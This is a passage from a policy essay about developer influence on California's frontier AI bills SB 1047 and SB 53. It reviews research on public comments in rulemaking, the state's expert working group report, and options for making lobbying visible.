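Only the developer knows how its unreleased models did in safety tests, what has gone wrong inside the company and what a new duty would cost it. Universities can't test a model without access to it. But writing a frontier AI bill also takes knowledge of law, risk and auditing, and many people outside the companies have worked on those subjects for years.

Of Anthropic's fifteen requests about SB 1047, perhaps three rested on facts that a developer knows best: how precisely it can describe its tests, what fine-tuning costs, and how long its engineers need to investigate an incident. Most of the others concerned matters such as perjury, pricing, whistleblowers and the choice of agency, on which a lawyer or civil servant could advise as well as an engineer. Even on those three, lawmakers could have asked someone else. Universities also fine-tune models, and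 officials who collect data breach reports know how quickly companies in other industries manage to send them.

But the private facts may matter most for the biggest question, how strict the law should be. If an unreleased model could already help someone make a biological weapon, the case for letting the state act before any harm occurs would be much stronger, and the company would have little commercial reason to disclose the danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes earlier versions of this problem. Oil companies documented the risks of climate change internally, and the suppression of independent research on tobacco limited what consumers could know. The report says it is not attributing the same motives to AI companies.

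Legislators can also require companies to disclose what they know. SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments and report some incidents, so whoever writes California's next AI law should know more than Wiener did when he wrote that one. By the same logic, each reporting duty that legislators cut in 2025 leaves their successors more dependent on the companies for information.

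### What businesses put on paper

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, four researchers at the University of Washington measured what evidence companies and others offer when the US federal government asks for comments on AI. They searched the Federal Register, where agencies publish proposed rules and requests for information, and kept 40 dockets (the public files on individual proposals) from ten agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped mass campaigns, some unreadable files, and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. That left 2,664 comments.

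An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted the sources that each comment cited. To check its accuracy, the researchers marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. Of the citations the model extracted, 80 to 82 percent were correct, and it found 81 to 90 percent of those the researchers had marked, depending on whether the comment used links, footnotes or a reference list. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

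Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. A business comment of average length cited about four sources. At the same length, trade groups, government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many, so a university would have cited nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. The researchers think this conflicts with the AI industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

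Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. The researchers suggest that firms may describe their own experience and leave the legal case to their associations. This fits the debate over SB 53, in which three trade groups sent the detailed objections and several of the largest AI companies sent no public letter of opposition.

The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more often than others did, as the food industry does in public health debates, but they found no reliable difference. More than half of the 779 commenters cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, including thirteen civil society organisations, ten businesses and nine universities. The paper's discussion section says that businesses refer most often to their own research, but its figures don't support this.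 About 16 percent of the research articles that businesses cited were their own, compared with 40 percent for universities. Businesses did stand out in one way, because 64 percent of their own articles that they cited had not been peer reviewed, though that figure is based on only 117 citations.

This evidence weakens the claim that lawmakers have nobody else to ask, but it has large gaps. "Business" here means any firm that commented on AI, not just the few that train frontier models. Companies usually publish their safety frameworks and reports on new models on their own websites, so the study may have counted these with news articles and blog posts. The researchers also warn that they could identify authors more easily for research articles than for websites, so the results may overstate how often universities cite themselves.

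A more serious problem is that the study counts only published evidence. It would miss an engineer's unpublished knowledge that a certain test takes six weeks, for example. So it shows that others readily supply published evidence, but it can't show how much unpublished knowledge the companies added.

The researchers borrow two roles from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the choice to one policy, while an honest broker widens the range of options. They class civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite every kind of source. This seems generous, since a group can cite many sources in support of a single demand. The researchers concede that their data don't record which options a comment favoured. They also don't know whether any agency used the evidence, and companies can say something different in private meetings.

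### Do comments change rules?

Research on other federal rules suggests that comments matter, but less than agencies' attention to them implies. Alexander Love studied 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to the summary in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, agencies changed no binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. They often cited comments that they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court. If he is right, a company's name in the explanation of a final rule is weak evidence that the company got what it asked for.

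A comment's wording is easier to trace into a final rule than its policy ideas. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted comments on policy, used an AI model to classify 1,000 pairs, each made up of a comment and a provision that the agency had changed or added. In 13.8 percent of the pairs, the final rule used phrases from the comment that were not in the proposal. In another 15.8 percent, the agency addressed the concern in its own words, and in 35.4 percent it rejected the suggestion. A human checker confirmed 80 percent of the cases of borrowed wording. The sample left out provisions that stayed the same, so borrowed wording is probably less common among comments in general.

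Rules also change a great deal for reasons unrelated to comments. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, matched 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to individual obligations in the rules, such as a deadline or a duty to report. The agency revised 69 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5 percent of the rest. But the difference was smaller within individual rulemakings and could have been due to chance, so the overall gap may exist because controversial rules both attract more comments and change more. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference.

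Leahey reports even more change in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. When this much text changes anyway, a clause that a company complained about may well change for some other reason, though not necessarily in the direction the company wanted. Nobody seems to have measured how often clauses change in California bills, so it is hard to judge how much influence Anthropic had when the legislature adopted all or part of eleven of its fifteen requests.

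Officials seem to respond to information. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found that requests for clearer wording led to changes more than half the time, and requests to change the substance much less often. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, studied letters from members of Congress to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and found that the commission responded more to high-quality comments than to powerful members. Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, found that most of the comments they examined on financial rules offered information, and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. However, a company would be more likely to make a threat by phone than in a public comment.

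Researchers disagree about whether business gets more out of the process. Some early studies found little sign that it does, while later ones found that business commenters influenced final rules and other commenters didn't. Fan and Yao think the inequality arises earlier, because only some groups have the staff to read a 200-page proposal and spot the clause that matters. This part of their evidence is weak, since they had to guess from the titles of comments which ones came from organisations, but the idea fits frontier AI well. Few groups other than the companies and a handful of safety organisations had reason to notice that SB 53 had stopped requiring a report when someone steals a copy of a model.

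An agency must consider the comments it receives, and a court can strike down a rule if it doesn't. But legislators and governors can ignore letters, which leaves more room for pressure and for plain disagreement.

### California's own experts

In September 2024, after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to advise him: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Twenty other people from the same three institutions contributed to their report.

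*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists no company affiliations on its title page, but some of its writers had links to the industry. Li had co-founded World Labs, an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and had publicly opposed SB 1047. Chayes had spent more than twenty years at Microsoft. Among the 24 outsiders thanked for reviewing the draft, Miles Brundage had worked at OpenAI and Helen Toner had sat on its board, though both have since criticised the company. It would be hard to assemble a group that understood frontier models and had no such links. Two other reviewers, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, were helping to write the EU's Code at the time, which suggests that there are few independent experts.

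The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and invited public feedback through a form. The final report came out on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The final report includes the feedback form and a summary of the criticism the group received and the changes it made. The process took nine months.

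The expert group's main advice was to "trust but verify". The experts wanted companies to publish more about their training data, safety practices and tests, and wanted the law to protect whistleblowers. They also recommended third-party evaluation and a safe harbour, which would legally protect outsiders who test a model in good faith. A group doing the industry's bidding probably wouldn't have written this, whatever its members' connections. But the experts took no position on any bill, so someone else had to turn their principles into legal text.

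The experts still relied heavily on the companies for evidence of what the newest models could do. They cited OpenAI's statement that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that they were needed, and Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks. Much of this appeared in the three months between the draft and the final version, and the experts concluded that evidence of serious risk had grown in that time. They didn't need private briefings because the companies had published their results. Independent experts can therefore judge a company's test results in its place, but they still depend on the company to provide them.

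The yearly audits that legislators later cut from SB 53 came from the experts' advice on third-party assessment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the audits would start only in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The committee's staff had dealt with the practical objection using public advice, so a lack of outside knowledge is a poor explanation for the cut. Somebody may have raised a technical problem that the experts and the staff both missed, but if so, nobody has published it.

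### Making requests visible

Lawmakers could keep taking the companies' advice and make it public. There are at least five ways to do this, and governments already use some version of each.

The simplest way to make lobbying visible is to publish a log of meetings. The White House office that reviews federal rules lists its meetings with outsiders, and European commissioners and their senior staff publish theirs with lobbyists. A log is easy to keep, and journalists and campaigners use it to count who gets the most meetings. There seems to be little evidence that it changes decisions. It also rarely shows what the visitor asked for, and it may push conversations onto the phone or down to junior staff whom the rule doesn't cover. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, deals with part of this by making visitors file a summary of their arguments, usually within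 two business days, which puts most of the work on the lobbyist.

Lawmakers could also publish any wording that outsiders send them. Federal dockets already do this when a comment proposes text, which is why researchers could trace phrases from comments into final rules. In 2013 the website LobbyPlag showed that members of the European Parliament had copied passages from lobby papers into their amendments to the EU's data protection law. Companies might object that their letters contain trade secrets. A legislature could let them black out facts about their models but not the proposed clause, since a clause meant to become law can hardly be secret. Publishing the wording would take little work, but it would depend on staff remembering to file what arrives by email, and a lobbyist could still describe the change aloud.

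Naming the source of each amendment would answer the question that Wiener's office couldn't. In the European Parliament, the member in charge of a bill already lists the organisations that gave input, but the list isn't tied to particular clauses. Several people often want the same change, so the rule would need careful wording. It could have staff list everyone who asked for a similar change, without deciding whose idea it was. The names would also have to be reliable. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies show commenters' identities so inconsistently that readers could reach wrong conclusions about who submitted a comment.

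This measure would take more staff time than a log, mainly in the last days of a session, when amendments come fastest. A sensible amendment might also fail because it has OpenAI's name beside it, and a company that foresaw this might ask a friendly trade group to send it instead.

American agencies already give written reasons on a large scale, because they must respond to significant comments on proposed rules. Courts long treated this as part of checking that a rule wasn't arbitrary. According to *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, the Supreme Court has since described it as a procedural duty under the main federal statute on rulemaking. Love's findings suggest that requiring reasons may not change rules much, because agencies explain themselves at length and mostly leave the text unchanged. The explanations are still useful for tracing influence, since a reasoned refusal shows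 what a company wanted and why it didn't get it.

Answering thousands of comments takes an agency a long time, but a committee could explain each important change in a paragraph. The danger is that committees will give vague reasons, like the "opposition concerns" that California's committee staff cited for the late changes to SB 53. It would have been more useful to explain which concern led legislators to drop the audits and why a 2030 start date didn't address it.

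Equal meeting time is the hardest of the five to get right. The closest rule in American law requires federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced in the views they represent. The EU did the opposite with the providers' workshops for its Code. Open comment doesn't solve the problem, because few of the people who may comment do so effectively. Rossi and Stack (2023), in *Representative Rulemaking*, argue that the comment process can't be called representative in the sense that American democracy usually values.

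Giving every group equal meeting time with officials would help only the groups that can use it. A writers' association with one policy officer can't prepare for as many meetings as Google, and if officials cut Google's time to match, they lose technical detail they may need. California's utilities regulator takes a better approach by paying consumer groups' costs of taking part in its cases when they contribute something useful. The money comes from the utilities and, in the end, their customers. A similar fund for AI bills would have to be independent of the companies, or the groups it paid would face the same suspicion as industry-funded academics.
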